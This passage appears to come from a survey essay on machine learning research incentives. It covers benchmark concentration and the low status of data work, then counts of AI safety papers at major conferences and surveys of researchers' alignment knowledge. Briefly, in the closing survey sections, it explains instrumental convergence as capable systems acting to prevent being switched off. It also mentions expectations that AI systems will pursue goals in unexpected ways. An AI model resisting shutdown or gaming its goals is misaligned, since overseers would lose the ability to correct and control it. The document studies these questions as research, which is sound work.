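Researchers write conference submissions to persuade reviewers from their own community, so Birhane and colleagues treat the papers as evidence of what authors believe that community values. This inference is reasonable, and *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives a first-hand example. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced postdoctoral researcher advised adding more equations to a paper. Without endorsing the system, the adviser explained that equations tend to persuade reviewers that a paper has technical depth, even when the equations are hard to follow.

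In their essay, written for a debate workshop at ICML, the two researchers criticize their own field and cite their own papers among the examples. They complain that authors present speculation as explanation, use mathematics to impress, choose words that promise more than the results support, and fail to find out which of several changes produced an improvement. In one case, researchers retested a series of language models whose creators had credited their gains to new designs. The gains had come from more careful tuning of the settings, and a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best in the retest.

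Lipton and Steinhardt suspect, though they label this speculation, that the field's rapid growth has left too few experienced reviewers and that attention from the press and investors rewards exaggeration. They concede that the field may progress faster with a quick, untidy literature than with a careful one. For example, a celebrated 2012 paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary, but waiting for those tests might have done the field more harm than good. Among other things, they proposed that conferences accept critical writing about whether a problem is valid, since a new algorithm or experiment can't settle that.

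Reading papers can't show what researchers privately care about. A researcher who worries about misuse but cuts the paragraph to make room for a table of results leaves the same published record as one who never thought about it. Reading papers also can't show why the literature focuses mainly on performance, since habit, reviewers' tastes, page limits and real indifference could each produce that focus. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% in 2018 and 2019, and they argue that the dominant values suit large companies. But many other things about the field changed over the same decade, so comparing the two periods can't show that companies caused the emphasis on performance.

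Their scales also don't measure attention to alignment. Their examples of performance include a sentence reporting high "robust accuracy", meaning accuracy on inputs altered to fool the model. Their examples of novelty include a sentence that describes the first attack algorithm for a particular kind of threat. Many researchers would count such work as safety research. Similarly, a paper on supervising AI systems could score high on performance and novelty without mentioning society, and still be about an alignment problem. The study shows how researchers justify their work, which is only loosely related to the topics they choose.

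### Whether methods papers should discuss harm

Defenders of the field can reply that highly cited methods papers are the wrong place to look for discussion of harm. Researchers who develop a faster way to train any neural network can't know whether it will be used in a hearing aid or a weapon, and their guesses would be of little use. Ranking papers by citations also favors such general methods, because they can earn citations from every branch of the field, while a study of one risky application interests fewer people. Discussion of harm may be taking place at other conferences.

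In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) respond to the view that social questions lie outside a machine learning researcher's role. They say that researchers need not become social scientists, but that those who advertise a social benefit should be prepared to defend it. They add that researchers also influence which projects and evaluation methods the field adopts. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) observes that the 100 papers spend their main text defending claims about performance and rarely defend claims about society.

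The gaps found in methods papers also seem to appear in papers about applications. Kou and colleagues report that papers in the application tracks of leading conferences still tend to rely exclusively on standard benchmarks, whereas papers at a long-running conference for deployed AI systems usually offer more varied evidence of benefit. They don't give a count, so this is an informed impression. Birhane and colleagues provide firmer evidence. Their sample included papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video, and these papers didn't mention surveillance or deceptive videos, even though such misuse was easy to foresee.

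The reply still weakens the 1% figure as evidence of neglect. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* separates concerns about research integrity, harm done during research and downstream consequences, and argues that they need different remedies. A methods paper can reasonably leave out downstream consequences if somebody else examines them well. But the researchers writing it choose their own test, so they can't leave that choice to others.

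### Many papers, few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which tests researchers choose. They drew on Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the datasets they used, and concentrated on 2015 to 2020. Their first analysis covered 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or judging the sentiment of a text.

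They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If researchers on a task use n datasets, and dataset i appears xᵢ times, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n Σⱼ xⱼ)

with a correction that multiplies G by n/(n − 1) because small groups otherwise look too equal. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a task has five datasets, one used 17 times and the others twice each. The corrected coefficient is then 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

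Researchers also borrowed heavily from other tasks. The table gives the median task in each group.

| Group of tasks | Papers using datasets borrowed from another task | Datasets in use that were made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In most groups, researchers had made more datasets for their own task than they had imported, but they used the imported ones more. This weakens the earlier case for using a good oversight benchmark to attract researchers, because a new benchmark helps only once reviewers know and accept it, which apparently never happens for many new datasets. Koch and colleagues doubt that rewarding people for making datasets would be enough to diversify the ones in use.

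A separate analysis of the whole catalogue found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses. The people who choose what goes into those datasets have therefore, in effect, defined success for thousands of other researchers.

Concentration on a few datasets isn't necessarily a fault, since it takes many studies to learn whether a test is any good, and some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, are available to only a few institutions. Borrowing datasets made for other tasks can be harmless too. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used datasets made for that purpose, but photographs collected for recognition research can also serve as examples of what a photograph looks like. Concentration rose more slowly in language research, perhaps because text is easier to collect or because its research communities are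 larger.

Borrowing a dataset does more damage when scores on it no longer relate to the data's original purpose. Paullada and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the dataset study, describe the history of a diabetes dataset collected from the Pima people, a Native American community. Researchers have used it thousands of times as a practice exercise in classification, but better scores on the exercise don't show whether anyone's health has improved. The community's participation in research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity among its members.

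Papers With Code depended on volunteers and automatic searches, and its coverage favoured recent papers, though the papers it missed tended to have little impact. The counts stop before the rise of chatbots, whose developers often report results on many tests. They also don't show whether researchers pick a familiar dataset to please reviewers or because they think it is the best test available.

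### How a test can favour one kind of model

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) argues that the choice of dataset can also influence which models researchers build. Its argument concerns deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Dotan later worked on the study of 100 papers, so the two papers are not fully independent.

Suppose one model classifies 80% of images correctly after training on a thousand examples and 85% after training on a million, while another classifies 60% and 95% correctly. The first model would win a contest with a thousand training examples, and the second would win one with a million. Both contests would be fair, but the number of examples would favour one kind of model before anyone entered.

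Dotan and Milli's main case is ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising the contents of photographs. Its 2010 edition had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories, while an established rival had 19,737 images in 20 categories. In 2012 the only deep learning entry won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's, and within two years nearly every entrant used deep learning. Yet deep learning models had already won four other vision competitions in the preceding 16 months without causing a comparable shift. Dotan and Milli conclude that ImageNet also led researchers to see a proper test as one with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. Companies then built chips and software for deep learning, which made it more attractive still.

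One objection is that deep learning was simply better, and that results on ImageNet showed this. Deep learning's later record supports the objection, since it has done extremely well at logical reasoning, which Dotan and Milli listed among its weaknesses in 2019. But most of the field's money and talent had gone into deep learning for years by then, so that record can't show what the alternatives would have achieved with similar support.

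Dotan and Milli's argument also concerns oversight. People can usually see how a small decision tree reached an answer, but they struggle to do so with a deep network. A contest scored only on accuracy doesn't reward models for being easier to understand. Researchers who care most about accuracy tend to build the network first and try to explain it afterwards, whereas those who consider explanation essential might start with a simpler model. The field mostly built the networks first, and much current interpretability research is an attempt to recover what a simpler model would have offered from the start. However, Dotan and Milli's case is a philosophical reading of one episode, and they don't test whether adding an interpretability score to ImageNet would have changed the outcome.

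### Why data work has low status

Collecting examples and deciding what the right answers are is a very practical form of specification work. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) asked why this work attracts so little prestige. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 people building AI systems for uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and wildlife protection. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on countries in East and West Africa. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes.

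The title is a quotation from an interviewee. Others said that organisations don't easily track or reward improvements to data, whereas a new model can lead to publications, citations and jobs. Clients expected impressive results and disliked paying for careful data collection. Interviewees also blamed their education. Their courses had used small, clean datasets and covered little about gathering new ones, but 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch at work.

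Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for a problem in the data that causes further damage later in a project. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one Indian project, a model predicted where poachers would strike so that patrols could be sent there, but the patrollers, who knew the forest, disputed the predictions. The developers then learned that most past attacks were missing from their data. Sending patrols to the wrong places could have left other areas exposed. The model might have fitted the recorded attacks perfectly, and its test score would not have revealed the problem, because the test data had the same gap.

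The 92% figure describes the practitioners interviewed, not AI projects in general. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and interviewees' referrals, and the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone at work. They also chose fields in which mistakes are costly and ready-made data are scarce, so cascades were probably more common there than elsewhere. The interviews are better evidence of how practitioners explain the low status of data work than of how often that low status causes failures.

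Not all of those explanations involve academic credit. Only nine of the 53 interviewees worked in universities, while 28 worked at startups, where the pressure came largely from deadlines, investors and customers. Conference incentives therefore can't fully explain the neglect. Shared training might, since most of the interviewees had degrees in computing or AI, but so might the expense of good data. One American team took unusual care when they had a rare chance to study part of the Nordic ocean. They wrote a plan for managing the data before collecting any, and their field notes even recorded the time of a lunch break, which later helped them diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset. They had a strong reason to be careful whatever the rewards, because they might not have been able to go back.

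## Counts of safety papers at the main conferences

The 100 highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read came from years when the main conferences published very little safety research. To measure how far this had changed, a group of researchers in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model sorted them by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 as safety papers, defined as those mainly about misalignment or the risks of highly capable models.

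| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. Adding NeurIPS will raise the number of safety papers but should affect their share less, since that share has been similar at all three conferences.

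The share rose 25-fold over the period, but that multiple depends on a very small starting count. If the model had found 14 safety papers in 2019 instead of nine, the rise would have been 16-fold. A safer summary is that safety research grew from almost none of the accepted papers to about one in twelve. The largest relative jump came between 2023 and 2024, when the share nearly tripled. The share has since grown by about two percentage points a year.

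### A second count and its checks

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety research if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. The share of such papers rose from 0.5% (34 papers) in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% (1,282 papers) in 2025. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

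The two counts are less independent than they look. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of the papers Silva and Oduro studied, and both teams used DeepSeek language models and similar definitions of safety. A mistake in one count could easily recur in the other.

Silva and Oduro did test their labels, however. Their first pass kept any paper that might concern safety or ethics, and their second dropped those where the concern was only a side note. They then had a model from a different family repeat both passes on samples. The models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first pass, with a chance-corrected score of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was more than a side note, but the chance-corrected score was only 0.46. That score falls when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here, and an alternative designed for such cases gave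 0.79.

One of the two researchers also judged all 131 disagreements between the models on the main labels, and agreed with the study's label in 96 (73%). The study's label for whether to keep a paper was right in only 12 of 30 cases. All 18 errors were papers that the first pass should have dropped, and Silva and Oduro had designed that pass to err toward keeping papers. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any mistakes both models made would have gone unnoticed.

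### Why the share rose after 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and conference papers usually appear several months after submission, so research prompted by it would have reached the conferences mainly from late 2023. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* shows that the number of papers on large language models rose steeply from 2023 and by 2025 exceeded the number on older leading topics, such as reinforcement learning, at all three conferences. Safety research may have grown largely because researchers had a new kind of system to study. Public concern about AI risk rose in the same period and could also explain the growth, so the timing doesn't show which was responsible.

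Some of the growth may also come from the definitions. Silva and Oduro count a paper on fooling a chatbot as safety research, but they put one on fooling a narrow image classifier under reliability. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would therefore be counted as moving into safety while doing much the same kind of work. But papers on attacks and robustness make up only a quarter of their safety papers, so this relabelling can't explain most of the rise.

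Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a broader measure, a keyword count of papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and explanation as well as safety. The number at six conferences grew from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. At the four general conferences, however, these papers were about 8% of the total in 2025, a share the report describes as flat since 2019. Security and safety was the largest of the four subtopics in 2025, with 641 papers.

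Researchers' interest in the consequences of AI may have grown as fast as the field while shifting towards safety. Silva and Oduro's figures offer some support for this, since ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at the machine learning and language conferences in 2025 while safety rose. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which analysed more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences, also describes a shift towards safety and controllability, as well as towards AI agents and systems that combine text with images.

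Keyword counts can misclassify papers, though. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested a list of 114 safety keywords on papers they had labelled by hand. The list caught 91% of the safety papers but also wrongly flagged 41% of the others. "Alignment", for example, can refer to lining up two medical images. They added a language model to remove these false positives. Stanford HAI's list is different and may be more accurate, but a flat keyword share is weaker evidence than it first appears.

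### What the safety papers study

Both classifications gave each safety paper one main topic. The table shows the larger topics and some smaller ones about the most serious risks.

| Topic | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
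| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming together account for 72% of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count and 60% in the three-conference count. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network when it produces an answer. Alignment training includes learning from people's comparisons of answers, and red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave.

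Scalable oversight is a much smaller topic, with 164 papers, or about one in every 340 that the three conferences accepted. Control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even if a model is trying to get around them, barely appears. The conferences also accepted only five papers on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to study it.

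The smaller figures depend on how papers are labelled. The three-conference count includes five times as many papers on dangerous-capability evaluations as Silva and Oduro's count, and its two extra years, 2019 and 2026, are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The classifications also differ for the early years. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 in one, while more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding models in the other. With only a few dozen papers a year, relabelling a handful can change the ranking of topics.

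Theory has become a much smaller part of the field. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell from 17.6% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers stayed roughly the same, at about six in 2020 and eight in 2025, while the rest of the field grew. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes a similar shift in the notable events of the field's history, with the share concerning foundations and strategy falling from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026.

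Silva and Oduro also recorded what kinds of evidence and methods each abstract mentioned. A paper could have several.

| Evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

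About 24 of the 2,182 safety papers studied people, which is very few for a field partly about whether people can supervise machines. However, Silva and Oduro didn't record the methods of ordinary machine learning papers, so their figures can't show whether safety researchers rely on automatic scores more than other machine learning researchers do. Safety researchers may simply be following the usual practice in machine learning.

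### Who writes and funds the papers

The team behind the three-conference count also searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. On these numbers, about 85% of the growth came from researchers with no visible connection to the dedicated safety community. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, which would not change that share much.

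Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, though university output needs a separate comparison. When each paper was counted only for the organisation that seemed to have led it, the top three were MATS (48 papers), a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors; Mila (46), an AI institute in Montreal; and Google DeepMind (42). The order of these three means little because the team credited papers more readily to non-profit groups such as Mila than to companies.

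Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The next largest, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. But 120 papers is only about 5% of the total, so direct grants from safety-minded donors can't account for most of the growth. The grants may have had an indirect effect by supporting early research that others later took up, which acknowledgements wouldn't reveal.

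Most of the new safety papers therefore seem to come from researchers who work under the field's ordinary rewards. The count doesn't show whether these researchers switched from other topics or were newcomers who started with safety. Li and colleagues found high turnover among authors, so many could be newcomers.

### Why another estimate is only 2%

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a much-cited lower figure in *Still a drop in the bucket*. It estimated that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The annual number grew 312% over those years but still made up only about 2% of AI research.

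This figure uses a broader definition than the conference counts. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, safety research aims to ensure that systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. The definition covers robustness, explanation, bias, alignment and reward specification. It excludes research agendas, studies of the field itself and most privacy research. ETO trained a classifier on sample articles that staff had labelled by hand, and the classifier sometimes mislabels articles.

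From 2019 to 2023, safety papers made up 0.9% of those accepted at the three main conferences. This is about half of ETO's 2% estimate for the same years, as expected from ETO's broader definition. The conference share exceeded 2% only after 2023, in years that ETO's estimate doesn't cover.

ETO also measures a different literature. Its database includes journal articles and preprints as well as conference papers, as long as they have an English title and abstract, and much of this work applies AI to other subjects. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical applications alone at roughly 10% of English-language AI research. Papers like these, such as a hospital team's study on training a network to read scans, raise the total even though the teams writing them were unlikely to work on alignment topics such as scalable oversight.

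Newer data allow a rough update. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's figures for AI research as a whole imply a total of about 1.85 million articles, so the safety share is about 3%. This is approximate because the published percentages are rounded, but it suggests that the share has risen outside the main conferences too, though much less steeply.

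How safety is defined can affect the count even more than the choice of literature. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified many of the same papers using a broad definition that includes robustness, verification and uncertainty. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro in their first pass classified only 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. The teams agreed far more often about ethics, at 81.1%.

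### Whose harms count as safety

Silva and Oduro argue that the most serious gap is in coverage of racial and social harms, especially harm to Black communities. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. The four machine learning conferences published more than three-quarters of all papers but only 30 of the 254 that focused on race.

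Their explanation draws on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that Western thought treats the white, well-off man as if he were all of humanity. In their view, AI safety has inherited this habit: it treats harm that might reach that man as a catastrophe, but classes harm to Black people as bias, which it leaves to other fields. They observe that AI companies' safety frameworks typically require action when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape human control, but not when it discriminates. They found two partial exceptions, at Nvidia and Cohere.

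Part of the result follows from the definition. Silva and Oduro instructed their model to class most work on social bias as ethics, so safety papers were bound to contain little of it. They acknowledge this and also tested the wording of each abstract rather than its class. Only three of the 254 race-focused papers described the harm in safety terms. The test helps, but a researcher can consider a harm urgent while calling it unfair rather than unsafe.

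A defender of the current arrangement could also say that safety and ethics researchers have divided the work. Race-focused ethics papers rose slowly, from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025. Many people in AI safety think their own subject should come first. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

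But the division doesn't hold when a safety measure causes the harm. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxicity filters, methods for making models less offensive and even alignment training can disadvantage speakers of African American English. Suppose the people who label examples for a filter mistake ordinary phrases in that dialect for insults. The filter will learn to delete harmless messages, and it will score well on a test that the same people labelled. This is a specification failure like that of the video recommender, because the designers wanted to remove abuse but specified something else. It is therefore part of the alignment problem, even if no one calls it safety.

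Someone who worries mainly about human extinction could use the same figures to make the opposite complaint. Silva and Oduro found just 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk combined, or 1.3% of safety research. Calling these subjects neglected too would be a slight overstatement, since concern about catastrophic risk may motivate an interpretability paper whose abstract doesn't mention it.

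Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to tying safety so closely to extinction. They argue that a narrow definition could drive away people who work on safety for other reasons and create resistance among those who doubt the predictions of extinction. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found through a search in November 2023, and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are familiar concerns in engineering. The search terms included "robust", which made such papers easy to find, but the review still shows that a sizeable technical literature existed before the jump in 2024.

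To measure how separate the safety and ethics communities are, Roytburg and Miller built a network of co-authors from 6,442 papers at twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and they describe two disagreements behind this. Some ethics researchers consider talk of remote catastrophes a distraction that draws money and talent away from people AI is already harming. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Like the complaint about benchmarks, this second complaint would lead researchers to set aside a problem that nobody has yet stated precisely.

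Their other results suggest a narrower divide. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of researchers were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. Of the pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% were connected, compared with 21.5% if the field labels were random. The figure was 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers and 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers, so part of the apparent gap between the fields may reflect a looser network in ethics.

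They also emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields. Shuffling the labels at random still gave 52.9%, so the 58.0% figure is weak evidence that the connection is unusually fragile. Most networks of scientists depend heavily on a few prolific people.

### Growth, gaps and incentives

The growth in safety papers is evidence against the idea that machine learning's rewards keep researchers away from safety altogether. Conference papers remained an important route to jobs throughout the period, and researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations wrote most of the new safety papers. Safety work can also bring them recognition. ETO found that the average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A few famous papers may account for much of that difference, and because ETO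 defines safety broadly, those papers may not be about alignment.

The usual incentives could even have caused the rise. In the earlier credit calculation, a benchmark made an oversight project attractive by shortening it and raising its chance of success. Chatbots had a similar effect on some safety topics. A student can now send a model 100 harmful requests and count how many it answers. If the best existing attack works on 40 of them and the student's works on 55, reviewers can see the improvement at once.

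An experiment on whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do is much harder to run than the attack. A doctoral student would need to recruit participants and find tasks that are too difficult for them but have answers the student can trust. A student with a deadline might reasonably choose the attack. On this account, researchers moved into safety for the same reasons they had stayed out of it, and they chose the parts where they could get scores quickly.

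The number of papers on red-teaming and the rarity of studies with human participants both fit this explanation. Interpretability fits less well, because it is the largest topic in both counts even though its researchers have no single agreed measure of whether they have understood a network. They may have chosen it out of curiosity, or because anyone can download an open model and study its internals. But most interpretability papers probably report some automatic score, so the topic is at best a partial exception.

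Differences in difficulty between topics could produce a similar distribution even if incentives had no effect. Researchers may avoid scalable oversight because they have few promising ideas, and some control experiments need models capable enough to be worth controlling. The newness of control research is a weaker explanation. Control became a distinct research programme only around the start of 2024, but 91% of the safety papers in the three-conference count date from 2024 or later, so papers on it have had time to appear.

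Much safety research also appears only in preprints, workshop papers, blog posts and company reports, which the conference counts leave out. Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it are both substantial work on whether a model is safe, but neither would add to the total. People at safety organisations often need conference papers less and may prefer to publish straight away. The nine conference papers on control are therefore a poor guide to how many people work on it.

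Classifying preprints and rejected submissions in the same way would help separate these explanations. If papers on control were just as rare among them, reviewers would be an unlikely cause, and difficulty or lack of interest would be more plausible. If researchers often submitted such papers but the conferences rarely accepted them, critics of peer review would have a much stronger case.

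## Surveys and interviews on what researchers know and think about alignment

Counts of papers can't show whether researchers who don't work on oversight have considered it and preferred something else, or have barely heard of it. If courses and conferences leave alignment out, many capable researchers probably know little about it, and teaching them more might change what they work on. Better teaching would achieve much less if they already know about alignment and think other problems are more worthwhile.

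### How many researchers recognise the terms

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and asked how well they knew eight technical terms. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published NeurIPS papers, and about 10% replied. The invitations also went to around 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and members of a safety fellowship in Cambridge.

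Academics made up 66.3% of respondents, industry staff 16.3% and safety researchers 9.3%. The rest did other work. These percentages match whole numbers of people only if about 86 answered the question about jobs, which would mean eight safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship, where Field was also working on the survey.

Four of the terms came from machine learning courses and four from reviews of alignment research. Each set included both widely known and specialised terms. The table shows the share of people who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

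| Term | Field | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
| Alignment problem | Alignment | 33% | 30% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Scalable oversight | Alignment | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Alignment | 63% | 70% |
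| Coherent extrapolated volition | Alignment | 77% | 80% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A system that runs a warehouse and one that searches for new drugs would both do worse if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

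The 43% for empirical risk minimisation is a useful check on the other figures. Most machine learning researchers do it for a living, and many respondents had probably done it for years without knowing the term. Someone could also have thought hard about how to check a model's work without ever meeting the phrase "scalable oversight". The gap between these two terms is only 15 percentage points over the whole sample, but it is 37 points among academics, so academics seem to know their own field's vocabulary much better than that of alignment.

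The paper's abstract and discussion overstate the gap by saying that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard of it.

People also accepted ideas whose names they didn't know. Of Field's respondents, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed a much larger group of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. When asked about the AI systems of 2043, 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, as the boat in the racing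 game did. Only 20% gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices. Most of these researchers therefore expected trouble with both specification and oversight.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Field's respondents who knew fewer of the safety terms tended to be less worried about AI. Field infers that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, courses could help, since unfamiliarity is easier to fix than disagreement.

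The correlation is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Squaring −0.23 gives about 0.05, so a straight-line relationship between the two answers accounts for about 5% of the variation in either one.

Some of Field's other comparisons look more impressive, but one of them rests on a small group. Among the roughly 25 people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% (about four people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

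The few safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average for the statement that risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics. Suppose that they were 8% of the sample and scored two points higher than everybody else on familiarity, and that among everybody else the two answers were unrelated. If familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, which is an assumption, the correlation for the whole sample would be

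r ≈ −(0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × 1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.16

where 1.7 is the gap between the two groups' averages and 1.19 is the standard deviation that Field reports for the statement. Most of the −0.23 could thus come from a handful of people whose job is AI safety, with little to be learned about why anyone else is sceptical. Recalculating the correlation without them would be an easy check.

Causation may also run the other way. Researchers who already worry about advanced AI are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary than those who think the subject is science fiction. A single survey can't distinguish this from Field's explanation. Field also acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Researchers who had read the alignment literature and found it unconvincing might not have wanted to spend another quarter of an hour on the subject,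 and their absence would make unfamiliarity and scepticism look more closely connected than they are.

Field ran an experiment that avoids some of these problems. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short passages, which were randomly assigned. The passage was an essay by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

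Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a difference between two passages would have been reliably detectable only if it was at least roughly 0.6 points on the five-point scale. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a much weaker treatment than a graduate course. The result is therefore mild evidence against the idea that sceptics merely haven't heard the argument, and it doesn't show what longer study would do.

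Some of the people who left written comments had clearly engaged with the argument. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a trend, and another thought that neural networks could never produce human-level AI. They may be wrong, but learning more vocabulary wouldn't change their minds. Others equated the concern with films in which machines turn on people, and their comments fit Field's explanation better.

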